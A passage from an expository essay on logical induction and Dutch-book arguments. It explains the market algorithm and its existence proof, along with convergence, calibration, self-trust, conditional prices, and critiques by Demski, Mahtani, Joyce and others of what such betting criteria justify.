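which is zero at a price of about 67 cents. At that price, the first trader sells a thirtieth of a ticket and the second buys the same amount, so one trader can gain only at the other's expense. If the list settles the sentences quickly and the second trader does better, the first trader's copies run out of money, starting with those that have the smallest budgets. Once its copies with budgets of up to $3 have stopped, its total weight is only 1/16, and the price rises to 76 cents.

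### The proof that no trader exploits the prices

The complete algorithm repeats four steps each day:

1. It runs the first n traders on the list to get their strategies.
2. It applies each budget, using the sentences proved so far to determine which worlds are plausible.
3. It adds up the weighted orders to form the combined trader's strategy.
4. It searches for prices at which that strategy can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world.

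These become the agent's prices for the day, and the traders can use them in their strategies from the next day on. The construction is not circular, because the combined strategy depends on past prices, which are already fixed, and on today's prices only through a formula the agent can read.

To prove that these prices satisfy the criterion, suppose that some polynomial-time trader exploits them. This trader appears at some position k on the list. If it starts trading on day k instead of day 1, its net worth changes by at most a fixed amount, so it still exploits the market. Its losses never exceed some whole number of dollars b, so its copy with budget b makes exactly the same trades and also has unlimited possible gains.

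That copy is part of the combined trader, with a weight of 2^(−k−b). The other copies can reduce the combined trader's net worth by at most $2. In every plausible world, therefore,

combined net worth ≥ 2^(−k−b) × (copy's net worth) − 2.

If the copy's possible gains were unlimited, the combined trader's would be too. But the price-setting step keeps the combined trader's gains below one dollar, so no polynomial-time trader exploits the market.

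The combined trader is not efficient, because its orders depend on calculations that no polynomial-time trader could finish. The proof does not need it to be efficient. By protecting the agent from this trader, the algorithm protects her from every efficient trader.

The algorithm also needs no built-in knowledge of arithmetic. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that it could receive the proved sentences in a code that hides their contents, for example as "#92305 or #19666 is true". The traders would still find patterns among the numbered sentences, and the prices would come to reflect them.

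### Learning from betting markets

Garrabrant and colleagues describe their work as extending an idea from *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012). In that paper's model, bettors with fixed opinions repeatedly bet on events whose outcomes they soon learn. Each bettor follows the Kelly rule, which sets the fraction of wealth to bet so that wealth grows as fast as possible in the long run. The market price is the one at which purchases equal sales.

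Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that this price is the average of the bettors' probabilities, weighted by their wealth. Suppose two bettors have 50 cents each and give an event probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4. The price is 60 cents. If the event happens, the first bettor ends with 50 × 0.8/0.6, or about 67 cents, and the second with about 33. If neither changes their opinion, the next price is about 67 cents, because the first bettor now has more of the money. An agent who began with equal credence in two hypotheses, one giving the event a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.4, would make the same change by conditionalizing.

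The market also does nearly as well as its best bettor. Beygelzimer and colleagues measure this with log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. If a bettor starts with a share w of all the money, the market's total log loss exceeds that bettor's by at most ln(1/w), because no bettor can end up with more than all the money. This holds for any number of rounds, even if an opponent chooses the outcomes. With 100 bettors who start with equal amounts, the limit is ln 100, or about 4.6, which is less than 0.005 a round over 1,000 rounds.

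The proof for logical induction relies on a similar limit, since in both models the most that a participant can win depends on its initial weight. If the combined trader can never gain a dollar, the inequality above implies that the copy of trader k with budget b can never be worth more than 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. With a $1 budget, this limit is $12 for the first trader and about 8 × 10³⁰ dollars for the hundredth.

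The bettors in the earlier model have to predict events, whereas a trader can profit just by noticing that two prices conflict. Garrabrant and colleagues consider this one of the main advantages of their approach, because each trader needs to know only a small piece of logic. It also makes the traders' winnings a weaker measure of the agent's progress. In the earlier model, every bet is settled before the next round, so a limit on the total penalty also limits the average error after a known number of rounds. In logical induction, a proof may take any length of time to reach the list, and some sentences are never proved, so a limit on what a trader can win does not determine when the agent's prices will become accurate.

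### No useful rate of convergence

A better algorithm could not solve this problem completely. As with the credences that Mercier and colleagues considered, no program can calculate for every sentence how long to wait for its price to reach a given accuracy. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this even for theorems alone, whose prices must settle at a dollar. The result applies to every logical inductor for a theory that can describe computer programs, such as Peano arithmetic.

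Suppose there were such a program. Given a sentence and a margin of error, it would name a day after which the sentence's price would always be within that margin of a dollar, provided that the sentence was a theorem. Anyone could then find out whether a sentence A was a theorem by running two searches side by side:

- One looks for a proof of A.
- The other goes through smaller and smaller margins, looking for a later day on which the price of A is still too low.

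If A is a theorem, the first search succeeds and the second never does. If A is not a theorem, the first search fails and the second succeeds, because a logical inductor's price for an unprovable sentence always settles below a dollar. Running both searches would therefore decide whether any given sentence is a theorem of arithmetic. No program can do this, so the program that outputs the day cannot exist.

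This means the criterion cannot come with a general guarantee like that of Beygelzimer and colleagues, though someone could still prove a rate for a particular series of theorems.

### Running time

The algorithm is also extremely slow. Garrabrant and colleagues do not give a running time, because it depends on the order in which the program lists the traders and the fractional prices. But suppose the combined trader bets on only 20 sentences and the program considers only prices in whole cents. There are then about 10⁴⁰ possible lists of prices, and the program may have to check each one in about a million worlds. Real searches would involve more sentences and finer prices.

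Any logical inductor must be too slow for the traders to simulate, as the previous section explained. This algorithm is much slower than that requires. Its list eventually includes traders that use n², n³ and every higher power of n steps, so no polynomial limits the time it needs just to run them all.

The agent cannot direct this effort either. If she wants to know about Goldbach's conjecture, she cannot make the algorithm concentrate on related sentences. Savage had asked for a theory that took account of the effort of thinking, and the algorithm does not account for it. It is also hard to see why a price has changed. In their shorter paper, Garrabrant and colleagues admit that the mechanism for updating beliefs is "not very transparent".

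"Logical Induction" does not propose the algorithm for practical use. It suggests that a simplified version might work in a limited field, with a small collection of very fast traders and an approximate method for finding stable prices instead of the exhaustive search. The existence proof would not cover this version, because the proof depends on including every permitted trader and on keeping the combined trader's gains below a dollar. The 2016 paper left open whether a simplified version would learn logical patterns well.

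## What the criterion implies about beliefs over time

All markets that satisfy the criterion share certain properties, whatever program computes their prices. Garrabrant and colleagues prove most of these properties by describing, for each one, a trader that would exploit any market without it. Many of these traders risk some money, which a bookie in the classical argument is not allowed to do. A stricter standard for valid books would exclude those traders, and we would lose that reason for requiring a rational agent to have the corresponding properties.

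### Prices that settle

The criterion implies, among other things, that the price of each sentence converges to a single value over time. If a price never settled, there would be two values that it kept crossing. A trader that holds at most one ticket could then exploit it by buying at the lower value and selling at the higher, as in the earlier example with 40 and 60 cents. The full proof uses a continuous trader that approximates this strategy.

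The trade is not a classical Dutch book, because the trader may lose money. After buying a ticket at 40 cents, the trader cannot tell whether the price will ever rise again, and it may be left holding a worthless ticket. A standard that forbids the bookie any risk therefore excludes this trader. The criterion allows it because the trader never has more than 40 cents at risk, however often it wins.

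Skyrms and the statistician Sandy Zabell instead derived convergence from the martingale property, that an agent's present credence equals her expected future credence. A bookie can profit without risk from anyone who violates it. An agent with the property expects every bet at her own prices to break even on average. The same trade, in which a bookie buys at 40 cents and sells at 60, shows how convergence follows. If he completes U rounds, he gains at least 0.2U − 0.4 dollars, since he can lose at most 40 cents on a last unsold ticket. She expects his average gain to be zero, so she must expect U to be at most 2 on average. She therefore gives probability zero to his completing infinitely many rounds.

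However, this shows only that she is certain her credence will settle. It may still fluctuate forever in a situation to which she gave probability zero.

### A coin that fits neither hypothesis

In Demski's example of such a situation, an agent is certain that a coin lands heads either one third or two thirds of the time. She starts with credence 1/2 in each hypothesis and conditionalizes on every toss, but the coin is actually fair. Each head doubles the odds of the two-thirds hypothesis and each tail halves them, so her credence depends only on how many more heads than tails she has seen.

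| Heads minus tails | Credence in the two-thirds hypothesis |
|---|---|
| −3 | 0.11 |
| −1 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.89 |

If she keeps tossing a fair coin, the difference will almost certainly return to each of these values infinitely often, so her credence never settles. She would predict the tosses better if she stayed at 1/2. A bookie can buy a ticket on the two-thirds hypothesis from her whenever her price is a third of a dollar and sell it back when the price reaches two thirds.

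No classical Dutch book exists against this agent, because her credences are coherent and she conditionalizes. In her defence, she can say that she was certain the coin was biased, and that a biased coin would almost certainly have made her credence settle. Demski answers that nobody's hypotheses include the real world in all its detail, so it matters how an agent performs when all her hypotheses are false.

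She could add more hypotheses, but a new coin may not fit those either. Suppose she allows for every possible bias, and the coin lands heads 5 times, then tails 25 times, heads 125 times, tails 625 times and so on. The proportion of heads is 17% after the first run of tails, 84% after the next run of heads and 17% again after the next run of tails. Her credence that the coin favours heads swings between nearly 0 and nearly 1.

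The bookie in these examples has no unfair advantage, since he knows nothing about the coin and looks only at the agent's prices. She is protected only by the ban on his taking risks. I think this is a good reason to relax the ban, because the fault seems real and the bookie can't expose it without taking some risk.

### A mathematician misled by true theorems

Conditionalizing on proofs can lead to the same kind of swings, and someone else can cause them deliberately. In *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, Demski imagines a mathematician who conditionalizes on each theorem of Peano arithmetic that someone proves to her. A computer can calculate her credences, which obey the probability axioms for "and", "or" and "not", and she gives no theorem credence 0. A "troll" who chooses which theorems to prove to her can push her credence in any claim she is unsure about as close to 0 or 1 as he likes,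 without telling her anything false.

To lower her credence in A, the troll finds a theorem B that she gives credence of at most 1/2, conditional on A. Such a theorem must exist. Otherwise, her credence given A would be above 1/2 for every theorem and below 1/2 for every sentence that arithmetic refutes, so a program could use her credences to separate the two groups, which no program can do. The troll then proves "A implies B" to her, which follows from B.

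Suppose her credence in A is 0.5, and her credence in B is 0.5 whether or not A is true. Learning that A implies B rules out the case where A is true and B is false, which had a weight of 0.25. That leaves 0.25 on A and 0.5 on not-A, so her credence in A falls to 1/3. A second theorem of this kind can lower it to 1/5, and a third to 1/9. The troll can raise it again by proving claims of the form "not-A implies C", and if A is undecidable, he can continue forever.

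The troll misleads her by withholding the stronger fact that B is true whether or not A is. If he had proved B, her credence in A would have stayed at 0.5. She could correct for this if she knew how he chose what to prove, just as someone shown only red balls from a mixed pit should consider who is picking them. Demski had not found a good way to model this. He also worries that a mathematician could mislead herself in the same way through her choice of proofs to study.

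A follow-up post, *An Untrollable Mathematician*, gives a way around the result, though Demski considers its starting credences crude. Logical induction avoids the problem in a different way, because its convergence theorem holds for every deductive process. It therefore covers any order in which a program might list the proofs, even if the program chooses them by watching the agent's prices. *An untrollable mathematician illustrated* describes logical induction as "untrollable but not exactly a Bayesian probability distribution". A troll can still mislead a logical inductor for a long time, since nothing limits how long a price may take to settle.

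### Coherence in the limit

The prices settle at coherent values. Every theorem settles at $1 and every refutable sentence at $0. If arithmetic proves that two sentences cannot both be true, the price of "one or the other" settles at the sum of the prices at which the two sentences settle.

If the price of a theorem settled at 95 cents, a trader could gain 5 cents a day once the theorem was on the list. If the prices of A, B and "A or B" settled at 40, 20 and 50 cents, a trader could wait until the list ruled out A and B both being true, then gain 10 cents a day by making Schwarz's book against the agent.

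Even a bookie who may risk nothing can make these trades, because the proof is already on the list when the bookie trades, and the agent loses in every plausible world. The agent could object only under Hacking's standard, and only if she had not read the list.

The criterion also requires the price of an undecidable sentence to settle strictly between 0 and a dollar. If the price falls towards 0, a trader can exploit it as in the earlier halving-price example, by buying an unlimited number of tickets for at most a dollar in total. But the list will never confirm that these tickets pay, so the trader's profit is never certain. A no-risk standard would therefore support coherence in the limit but would not prevent an agent from becoming certain of something that arithmetic leaves open.

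Coherence in the limit is easy to achieve. Garrabrant and colleagues note that, for theorems alone, an agent could price every sentence at $0 until its proof arrived and then raise the price to $1. Setting good prices before the proofs arrive is the difficult part.

### Learning a pattern before the proofs arrive

Suppose that a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but takes much longer on each new input. Running the program on any one input gives a proof in arithmetic that the output is 0, 1 or 2 for that input, but suppose that no proof in arithmetic covers all inputs at once. The sentence "on input n, the program outputs 0, 1 or 2" is easy to write, even when n is so large that nobody could check it in a lifetime.

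Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if a polynomial-time program can write out a series of theorems, a logical inductor's price for the nth theorem on day n approaches a dollar as n grows. The proof of the nth theorem might not reach the list until day 2ⁿ, but for large enough n, the agent will be confident of the theorem on day n. They compare the agent to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who received many formulas without proofs from Srinivasa Ramanujan. After verifying enough of them, Hardy could reasonably trust the next one before proving it.

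A trader can enforce this by waiting for a day when the price of that day's theorem is below, say, 95 cents. It buys one ticket, waits for the proof, collects at least 5 cents in profit and starts again. It never has more than 95 cents at risk, so it would exploit the market if the price fell below 95 cents infinitely often.

The agent also learns how sentences are related before she can tell which are true. On input n, the program outputs exactly one of 0, 1 and 2. If she prices these outputs at 50, 30 and 10 cents, a trader can buy all three tickets for 90 cents and collect a dollar once the list settles the output. To avoid repeated losses, she must make the three prices add up to about a dollar by day n for large enough n, even if running the program would take centuries.

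Hacking's standard excludes these trades, because the agent does not yet know that the sentences are true or that exactly one of the three outputs is correct. The no-risk standard also excludes them, because the trader would lose money in some worlds that are plausible when it buys. Taken literally, the could-have-known standard counts each trade as a valid book, because the agent could have run the program. The agent would then be blameworthy even for the first theorem she underpriced.

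The criterion is more lenient. She violates it only if she goes on underpricing theorems of the same kind while the list keeps confirming earlier ones. It also doesn't assume that the trader knows the sentences are theorems. Every pattern that a fast program can generate has a trader that follows it. Some of these patterns are false, and the traders that follow them lose money.

### Calibration

An agent is well calibrated if about 80% of the claims she prices at 80 cents are true, and similarly for other prices. If 90% of those claims are true instead, a trader who buys a ticket on each gains 10 cents per ticket on average.

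However, the trader has to wait for its earlier bets to settle before making more. Otherwise its worst plausible loss may grow without limit, like that of the trader who piled up bets on unproved theorems. In that case it does not exploit the market, even if nine tenths of its tickets eventually pay.

Betting on one claim at a time would limit the risk, but the claims that come up just after each bet settles might not be typical. A trader can avoid both problems by betting in batches. It divides $1 equally among a large batch of claims and waits for the list to settle them all. At 80 cents a ticket, $1 buys 1.25 tickets in total. If 90% of the claims are true, the tickets pay about $1.12, a gain of about 12 cents.

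The trader then bets another dollar on a new batch, several times as long as all the claims before it. Because the batches are so long, the proportion of true claims in each must approach the long-run 90%. A few early batches may lose money, but only a limited amount in total. After that, the trader gains about 12 cents a batch and never has more than a dollar in unsettled bets.

This argument assumes a long-run proportion exists. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a series of claims in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The claims in each group are all true if a very distant digit of pi, chosen for that group, is even, and all false otherwise. An agent who cannot predict these digits should price every claim at 50 cents. But if the groups happen to alternate between true and false, 91% of the first 111 claims are true, and only 9% of the first 1,111. Her prices are reasonable, but she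 looks badly calibrated for most of the series.

Under the theorem, the proportion of true claims among those the agent prices at about 80 cents either settles at about 80% or never settles but returns to about 80% infinitely often. The agent does better on claims with good feedback, where a fast program can work out how each claim turned out before the next one is due. On these, the average difference between her prices and the truth must shrink to zero, even if the proportion of true claims keeps changing.

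An agent can be well calibrated overall while mispricing claims in a predictable way. Suppose half the claims she prices at 80 cents are obvious truths, and only 60% of the rest are true. Overall, 80% are true, which matches the price. But a trader that can recognise the obvious truths will buy tickets on them and sell tickets on the others, gaining an average of 20 cents per ticket. The criterion therefore requires prices to be right on average within every group of claims that a permitted trader can pick out, as long as the proportion of true claims in that group converges.

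This is why it was wrong to price "the nth digit of pi is odd" at 90 cents for a thousand digits in a row. A fast program can compute the nth digit by day n, so a logical inductor will eventually learn these digits. If no permitted trader can find a pattern in the digits that are too distant to compute, the price of "this digit is odd" approaches 50 cents for them, and the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches 10 cents. The agent thus gets reasonable prices without computing the digits, which neither coherence in the limit nor Hacking's standard could guarantee.

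The no-risk standard would exclude the calibration trader, because no single batch guarantees a profit. But the trader needs no information that the agent lacks. Its only advantage is that it uses the record of her past prices and the results on the public list.

### Trust in later prices

The criterion also requires an agent to trust her own future prices to some extent. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this for any sequence of sentences that a fast program can write out. As n grows, the difference between the agent's price for the nth sentence on day n and the price she expects to give it on a chosen later day shrinks to zero. This is an approximate version of the martingale property.

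A trader can enforce it with the earlier book and a certificate that pays the agent's future price. The market does not sell such certificates, but it sells tickets on sentences about its own future prices, because a program calculates those prices. Ten tickets can approximate a certificate. The first pays 10 cents if the later price is above 0, the next pays 10 cents if it is above 10 cents, and so on up to 90 cents. If the later price is 73 cents, eight tickets pay a total of 80 cents. With a thousand smaller tickets, the error would be at most a tenth of a cent.

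The certificate book carries no risk if everyone can see the later price. But here the trader may have to wait for the list to settle what that price was, and until then the price is different in some plausible worlds. By Briggs's standard, the related book against agents who violate Reflection reveals only self-doubt, so she would probably consider an agent who failed this test less seriously at fault than an incoherent one.

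The paper does not require full Reflection, under which the agent's price for A, given that her later price will be r, must be r. A counterexample is a sentence X that, like the earlier one, is about its own price. X is true if and only if the agent's price for it on a certain later day is below 50 cents. If that price is exactly 50 cents, X is false, so she should pay nothing now for a ticket on X that is void unless her later price is exactly 50 cents. Reflection would require her to pay 50 cents for it.

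Garrabrant and colleagues replace the exact condition with a gradual one. For a chosen price p and a small margin δ, let the weight w be 0 if the later price is p or less, 1 if it is at least p + δ, and in proportion in between. Their self-trust theorem states that

expected value of (w if A is true, otherwise 0) ≥ p × expected value of w,

apart from an error that shrinks to zero over a series of sentences. Roughly speaking, if the agent supposes that she will later be more than 95% confident of A, she must be at least 95% confident of it on that supposition.

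The weakened principle gives sensible results for X. The later price of X must be extremely close to 50 cents, because otherwise traders could profit. If p is 0.49 and δ is 0.005, then w is almost certain to be 1, and the principle requires only that the agent price X at 49 cents or more now, which she does. If p is 0.5, then w is above 0 only when X is false, so the left side is 0. The principle still holds, because the later price is so close to 50 cents that the expected value of w is also almost 0. The agent can generally trust her later prices while recognising that her later self cannot price X correctly.

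This self-trust avoids Christensen's objection about the drug LSQ. A logical inductor's "later price" is whatever its program would calculate from the list, which is a fact of arithmetic. A drug or a faulty chip might change the number a person reports or a screen displays, but not the correct result of the calculation. The theorem therefore gives an agent no reason to trust a corrupted future self, and she cannot use it to check whether the number on the screen is correct.

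### Conditional prices and daily changes

A logical inductor also has conditional prices. The price of A given B is the price of "A and B" divided by the price of B, capped at a dollar. The cap is needed because the inductor may price "A and B" higher than B before it has learned how the sentences are related. If it prices "A and B" at 12 cents and B at 1 cent, the price of A given B would be $12 without the cap.

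Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the conditional prices given B are a logical inductor for the theory that results from adding B to the axioms, so they also converge, become coherent and learn patterns. The result also holds for an infinite sequence of additions, so one could start with no axioms and condition on those of Peano arithmetic one by one.

The conditional ticket from Lewis's book helps explain why. Suppose a trader could exploit the conditional prices. Whenever it would buy a ticket on A at a conditional price of r, it could instead buy a ticket on "A and B" in the original market and sell r tickets on B, at no net cost. If B is true, the two trades gain or lose the same amount as a ticket on A bought for r. If B is false, neither ticket pays. The trader would therefore exploit the original market too. Even the strictest standard would allow the conditional tickets themselves,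 though the trader may still take risks with them.

The theorem shows that a logical inductor's conditional prices also satisfy the criterion. It does not show that the inductor updates by conditionalization, with tomorrow's prices equal to today's prices given whatever the list adds overnight, because two markets can both satisfy the criterion and still disagree on any particular day. The algorithm's prices can also change on a day when the list does not, because a trader has run out of money or a new one has started trading.

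Some of these changes could not come from conditionalization, which never raises a credence of 0. Jeffrey's theory does not allow that either, but the algorithm raises the price of most theorems from 0. The criterion permits this because a bookie's gain from the change is limited. Garrabrant and colleagues show that an agent could set every price to 0 on day 23 and still be a logical inductor, as long as she returned to her usual prices afterwards.

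Lewis's book does not rule out such updates, because it requires a bookie who can predict them. The agent's program determines her response to every proof, so a bookie with unlimited time could predict it. Permitted traders generally cannot, which puts them in the same position as a bookie facing a radical probabilist whose next change of mind nobody can foresee.

Traders can still profit from a response that is wrong on average. Suppose the agent's price for H given E is 60 cents, and the list will settle E by a certain day. If E turns out to be true, her price for H on that day may be 40 cents or 80 cents. But a further theorem in the paper extends the martingale property to weighted averages of later prices, and it implies that her expected price for H on that day, given that E is true, must be about 60 cents. The approximation improves over a long series of such sentences, as long as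 the price of E does not approach 0. A logical inductor therefore need not conditionalize on each proof, but it must expect its responses to agree with conditionalization on average.

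## Whether the Dutch-book criterion does any justifying work

Judging whether a Dutch book is valid requires an account of what the agent could have known. A reader of Demski's work on radical probabilism argued that anyone with such an account can use it to judge the agent's beliefs directly, without imagining a bookie, so the books seem to add nothing.

Letting the bookie use only what the agent actually believed avoids the question of which books count. But the reader objected that this leaves the problem to whoever designs the agent.

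The same objection applies to logical induction. A natural reason to care whether polynomial-time traders can exploit an agent is that an agent can realistically learn, in the long run, whatever a polynomial-time program can work out. But the evidence for this is that an algorithm exists that learns these things. The algorithm then shows what an agent can learn, and the appeal to traders seems to remain only out of habit.

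### Which came first

Demski replied that the objection gets the history backwards. By his account, finding the criterion was the hard part, and the algorithm followed soon after. The 2016 paper fits this account. Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen properties that earlier writers had wanted in a reasoner who does not know all of logic. They designed their algorithm to have only two of them: a program can calculate its probabilities, and nobody can run a Dutch book against it in practice. They call the Dutch-book arguments of Ramsey, de Finetti and others "a key inspiration". The restriction to fast traders owes something to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who argued in 2013 that questions about logical uncertainty cannot be answered without the theory of computational complexity.

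This history shows that Dutch books helped people find the theory, but not that avoiding them is what makes reasoning good, since a bad argument can also lead to a good theory. Still, if Demski is right that the criterion came before the algorithm, his reply answers part of the charge of circularity, because nobody could have chosen the criterion by looking at what the algorithm could do. Whether any computable agent could meet the criterion was an open question until the algorithm showed that one could.

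The objection also assumes that we can judge an agent by what she could have known, but for many questions nobody can find that out. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) know of nobody who has established whether the nth digit of pi can be guessed better than chance in fewer than about n steps. A theory that judged agents directly by what they could have known about distant digits would have to settle this question. The criterion avoids it by requiring an agent to predict the digits only if some permitted trader can. The traders let us state a standard without first listing everything it requires an agent to learn.

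### One source for many properties

Demski's second reply was that, without the criterion, the algorithm's good properties would be a disorganised list, with no explanation of why they occur together. They occur together because the algorithm satisfies the Dutch-book criterion. Of the fifteen properties that Garrabrant and colleagues did not design for, ten follow from the criterion, including coherence in the limit, calibration and self-trust. Garrabrant and colleagues take this as evidence that the criterion captures part of what it means to reason well about logic.

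In this argument, the properties support the criterion. Someone who already believes that a good reasoner is well calibrated has a reason to accept the criterion, because it implies calibration. She cannot use the criterion to prove that good reasoners are well calibrated. But if nine properties are independently plausible and all follow from one criterion, a tenth that follows from it becomes more plausible too. For example, few people would have proposed the gradual version of self-trust, with its margin δ and its weights, for its own sake. It follows from the same criterion as calibration and coherence, which gives us some reason to accept it.

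How much reason depends on what the criterion leaves out. Five of the seventeen properties do not follow from it:

- **Learning from examples.** Confidence in a general claim should approach certainty as the agent sees more and more of its instances.
- **Efficiency.** The algorithm should be fast enough to use.
- **Directed effort.** The agent should concentrate on the claims that matter to her decisions.
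- **Impossible suppositions.** The agent should have sensible answers to questions such as what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false.
- **Old evidence.** A new theory should gain support from explaining facts that the agent already knew, as Einstein's did from Mercury's orbit.

The algorithm lacks the second and third, and Garrabrant and colleagues say it is unclear whether it has the last two. Learning from examples, which resembles Gaifman's condition, is the most revealing omission, because no computable method can combine it with coherence in the limit. In 2013, Marcus Hutter and colleagues proposed probabilities that allow this kind of learning, but no program can even approximate them. Garrabrant and colleagues settled this conflict between learning and computability by requiring a computable method from the start, not by applying the Dutch-book condition.

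### What polynomial time reveals

Most agents could not have known everything that a polynomial-time program can work out. The criterion permits a trader that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps on day n, which is 10¹⁰⁰ steps on day 10, more than any physical computer could perform. An agent limited to polynomial time could not meet the standard either, because a logical inductor must be too slow for its traders to simulate. An agent "could have known" these things only if it has more time than the traders that test it. The criterion therefore cannot require two reasoners with the same resources to each know whatever the other could have worked out.

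The theorems also give no reason to prefer polynomial time to other limits, such as n² steps. Holding an agent to one limit rather than another requires a better reason than that it makes proofs easier.

Even with the limit fixed, the criterion does not determine how much a particular agent should know by a particular day. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, lists this as a gap in the theory. Logical induction gives no upper bound on what a reasoner with limited resources can do and no usable estimate of how much computation a given task needs, so we can only guess whether an agent could have known something by a given day.

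The guarantee also does little to rule out early mistakes. The whale agent's prices of 60 and 50 cents are enough to make her irrational today under the basic Dutch-book argument, but they don't violate the logical induction criterion. She could keep those prices for a thousand years and still be a logical inductor if she priced well afterwards. Every record of a real agent's beliefs is finite, so no such record can violate the criterion. The criterion applies to a method of forming beliefs that the agent follows forever, and it gives the whale agent no reason to change her prices today.

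Demski makes this weakness look more like a virtue by suggesting that we give up any sharp distinction between logical and empirical mistakes. An agent who keeps losing to the same bookie can infer that he knows something she does not, whether he has watched more sunrises or calculated the third side of a triangle, and she can adjust. If she recognises a bookie's trick at once, she had already learned its lesson. On this view, her fault is continuing to fall for a trick, not falling for it in the first place, and a good learner loses only a limited amount to each trick before she catches on.

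This answers the charge of circularity better than either of the replies about the criterion's origin, because it relies on her observable record of losses instead of the unobservable question of what she could have known. But we still have to limit which traders count. The trader that simulates the market beats every computable agent round after round, and she can't learn from her losses to price the next sentence correctly. To excuse her, we have to exclude that trader, but her record of losses doesn't distinguish it from a trader she should have learned to stop losing to.

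### Accuracy instead of money

Demski acknowledges that many philosophers now think Dutch-book arguments focus too much on practical losses and prefer arguments that appeal only to the aim of being right. James Joyce gave the best-known argument of this kind in 1998. It starts with a measure of how far credences are from the truth, such as the popular Brier score. The Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between each credence and the claim's truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, so lower scores are better.

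The whale agent's credences were 0.6 and 0.5, and the nearest coherent ones are 0.55 and 0.45.

| | Score of 0.6 and 0.5 | Score of 0.55 and 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| All whales are mammals | 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.41 | 0.2025 + 0.2025 = 0.405 |
| Some whale is not a mammal | 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.61 | 0.3025 + 0.3025 = 0.605 |

The coherent credences are closer to the truth in both cases, so she can tell that they are better without knowing anything about whales. Joyce proved that every incoherent set of credences has a rival that is closer to the truth in every case. This argument doesn't involve betting, so it avoids the difficulties about bus fares and the package principle. However, the more accurate credences might fit the agent's evidence less well, and Pettigrew, among others, has discussed how to weigh accuracy against fit with the evidence.

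The accuracy argument still depends on which possibilities count. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd, and an agent who has not computed it has a credence of 0.5 in each of "odd" and "even". Her inaccuracy score is 0.25 + 0.25, or 0.5. If we count only logically possible situations, the digit is odd in all of them, so credences of 1 in "odd" and 0 in "even" are certain to score 0, and she is irrational. If we also count the situations she has not ruled out, those credences score 2 when the digit is even, and no rival credences beat hers in both cases. Like a Dutch-book argument, an accuracy argument therefore requires logical omniscience unless we also count situations the agent has not ruled out.

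### Mahtani's case against both arguments

Mahtani concludes in *Dutch Book and Accuracy Theorems* that neither kind of theorem can justify any principle of rationality. Both kinds refer to a guaranteed result, either a betting loss or a gain in accuracy, but "guaranteed" can mean many things. Its meaning depends on which possibilities we include (for example, only worlds in which the agent has her actual credences), whether those possibilities are possible worlds or interpretations of the words, and what it takes for a betting ticket to pay.

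To illustrate the last of these, Mahtani uses Eric Blair, who wrote as George Orwell. In one possible world, a man called Eric Blair never writes a book, and somebody else writes *Animal Farm* as George Orwell. As with Hesperus and Phosphorus, the usual account of names implies that the claim "Orwell is not Blair" is not true even in that world. But if we supposed that this world was the actual one, we would conclude that Orwell was not Blair, so in David Chalmers's terminology the world "verifies" the claim. If tickets pay out according to what a world verifies, someone can doubt that Orwell is Blair without facing a sure loss.

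Someone who wants to derive a rule of rationality from the theorem has three ways to deal with all these readings:

1. **Combine them.** If an agent is irrational whenever any reading counts a book against her, almost everybody is irrational, because one reading includes only the actual world. If every reading has to count against her, nobody is.
2. **Accept them all.** Each reading then has its own sense of "irrational", and the word no longer means much.
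3. **Choose one.** The obvious way to choose is to see which reading condemns the agents who seem irrational. But anyone who disagrees about those agents will reject the choice.

Mahtani considers the third option the most natural and finds no way to choose without assuming the conclusion. She allows that exploitability and irrationality might help explain each other, but then neither could independently prove the other.

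This is a more general form of the circularity charge, and logical induction is a useful test of it. The existence proof lets us narrow the possible readings of the criterion without relying on judgments about which agents seem irrational. A standard that no computable agent could meet is a poor standard for computable agents, so we can reject the reading that counts every logically possible situation and lets the bookie use any computation. Many classes of traders remain, and Mahtani is right that the theorem gives no basis for choosing among them.

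Her conclusion still seems too strong, because it depends on what the opponent doubts. Suppose someone accepts the polynomial-time limit, plausible worlds and the idea that limitless losses are a fault, but sees no need for their credences to converge or to be well calibrated. None of these premises is about convergence or calibration, so the proof that their credences must have both properties gives them a new reason to accept those requirements, without begging the question. This kind of argument cannot persuade someone who rejects the limit itself, but the same is true of any argument whose opponent rejects a premise.

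### Probability as a betting game

Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk, two of the developers of defensive forecasting, base probability on the game between forecaster and sceptic. The sceptic starts with a fixed capital and may never go into debt. The more the sceptic multiplies this capital, the stronger the evidence against the forecasts.

Suppose the forecaster gives heads a probability of 0.5 on every toss, and the sceptic starts with $1 and always bets a tenth of the current capital on heads at even odds. Each head multiplies the capital by 1.1 and each tail by 0.9. If 600 of the first 1,000 tosses land heads, the sceptic ends with about $3.4 million, having never risked more than the original dollar. A finite record can therefore count heavily against a forecaster here, which is impossible under the logical induction criterion. Each bet on a toss is settled before the next toss, whereas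 a bet on a logical sentence may still be open when the next bet is made, because proofs need not arrive in time.

The sceptic's success shows that the forecasts were bad, but not that the forecaster was irrational, since she may have had no reason to suspect the coin before the first toss. We can therefore conclude less about rationality from this approach than from a Dutch-book argument, but it needs fewer assumptions about what she could have known. It still needs some, because a sceptic who saw each toss before betting could ruin almost any forecaster. The no-advantage condition thus becomes a rule of the game, which must specify who moves first and what each player sees. Even in defensive forecasting, the forecaster protects herself only against the betting formulas that somebody has chosen to include.

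### Testing hypotheses about what to choose

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* sets a standard for choices instead of credences. In each round, an agent chooses one of several options, estimates her reward on a scale from 0 to 1 and then receives it. She competes with a collection of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. Oesterheld and colleagues count her as rational if she meets two conditions:

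- **No overestimation.** In the long run, her estimates do not exceed her rewards on average.
- **Fair tests.** If a hypothesis keeps promising more than she estimates, she must keep trying its advice. She may go on rejecting it only if its total rewards in these tests fall further and further below its total promises.

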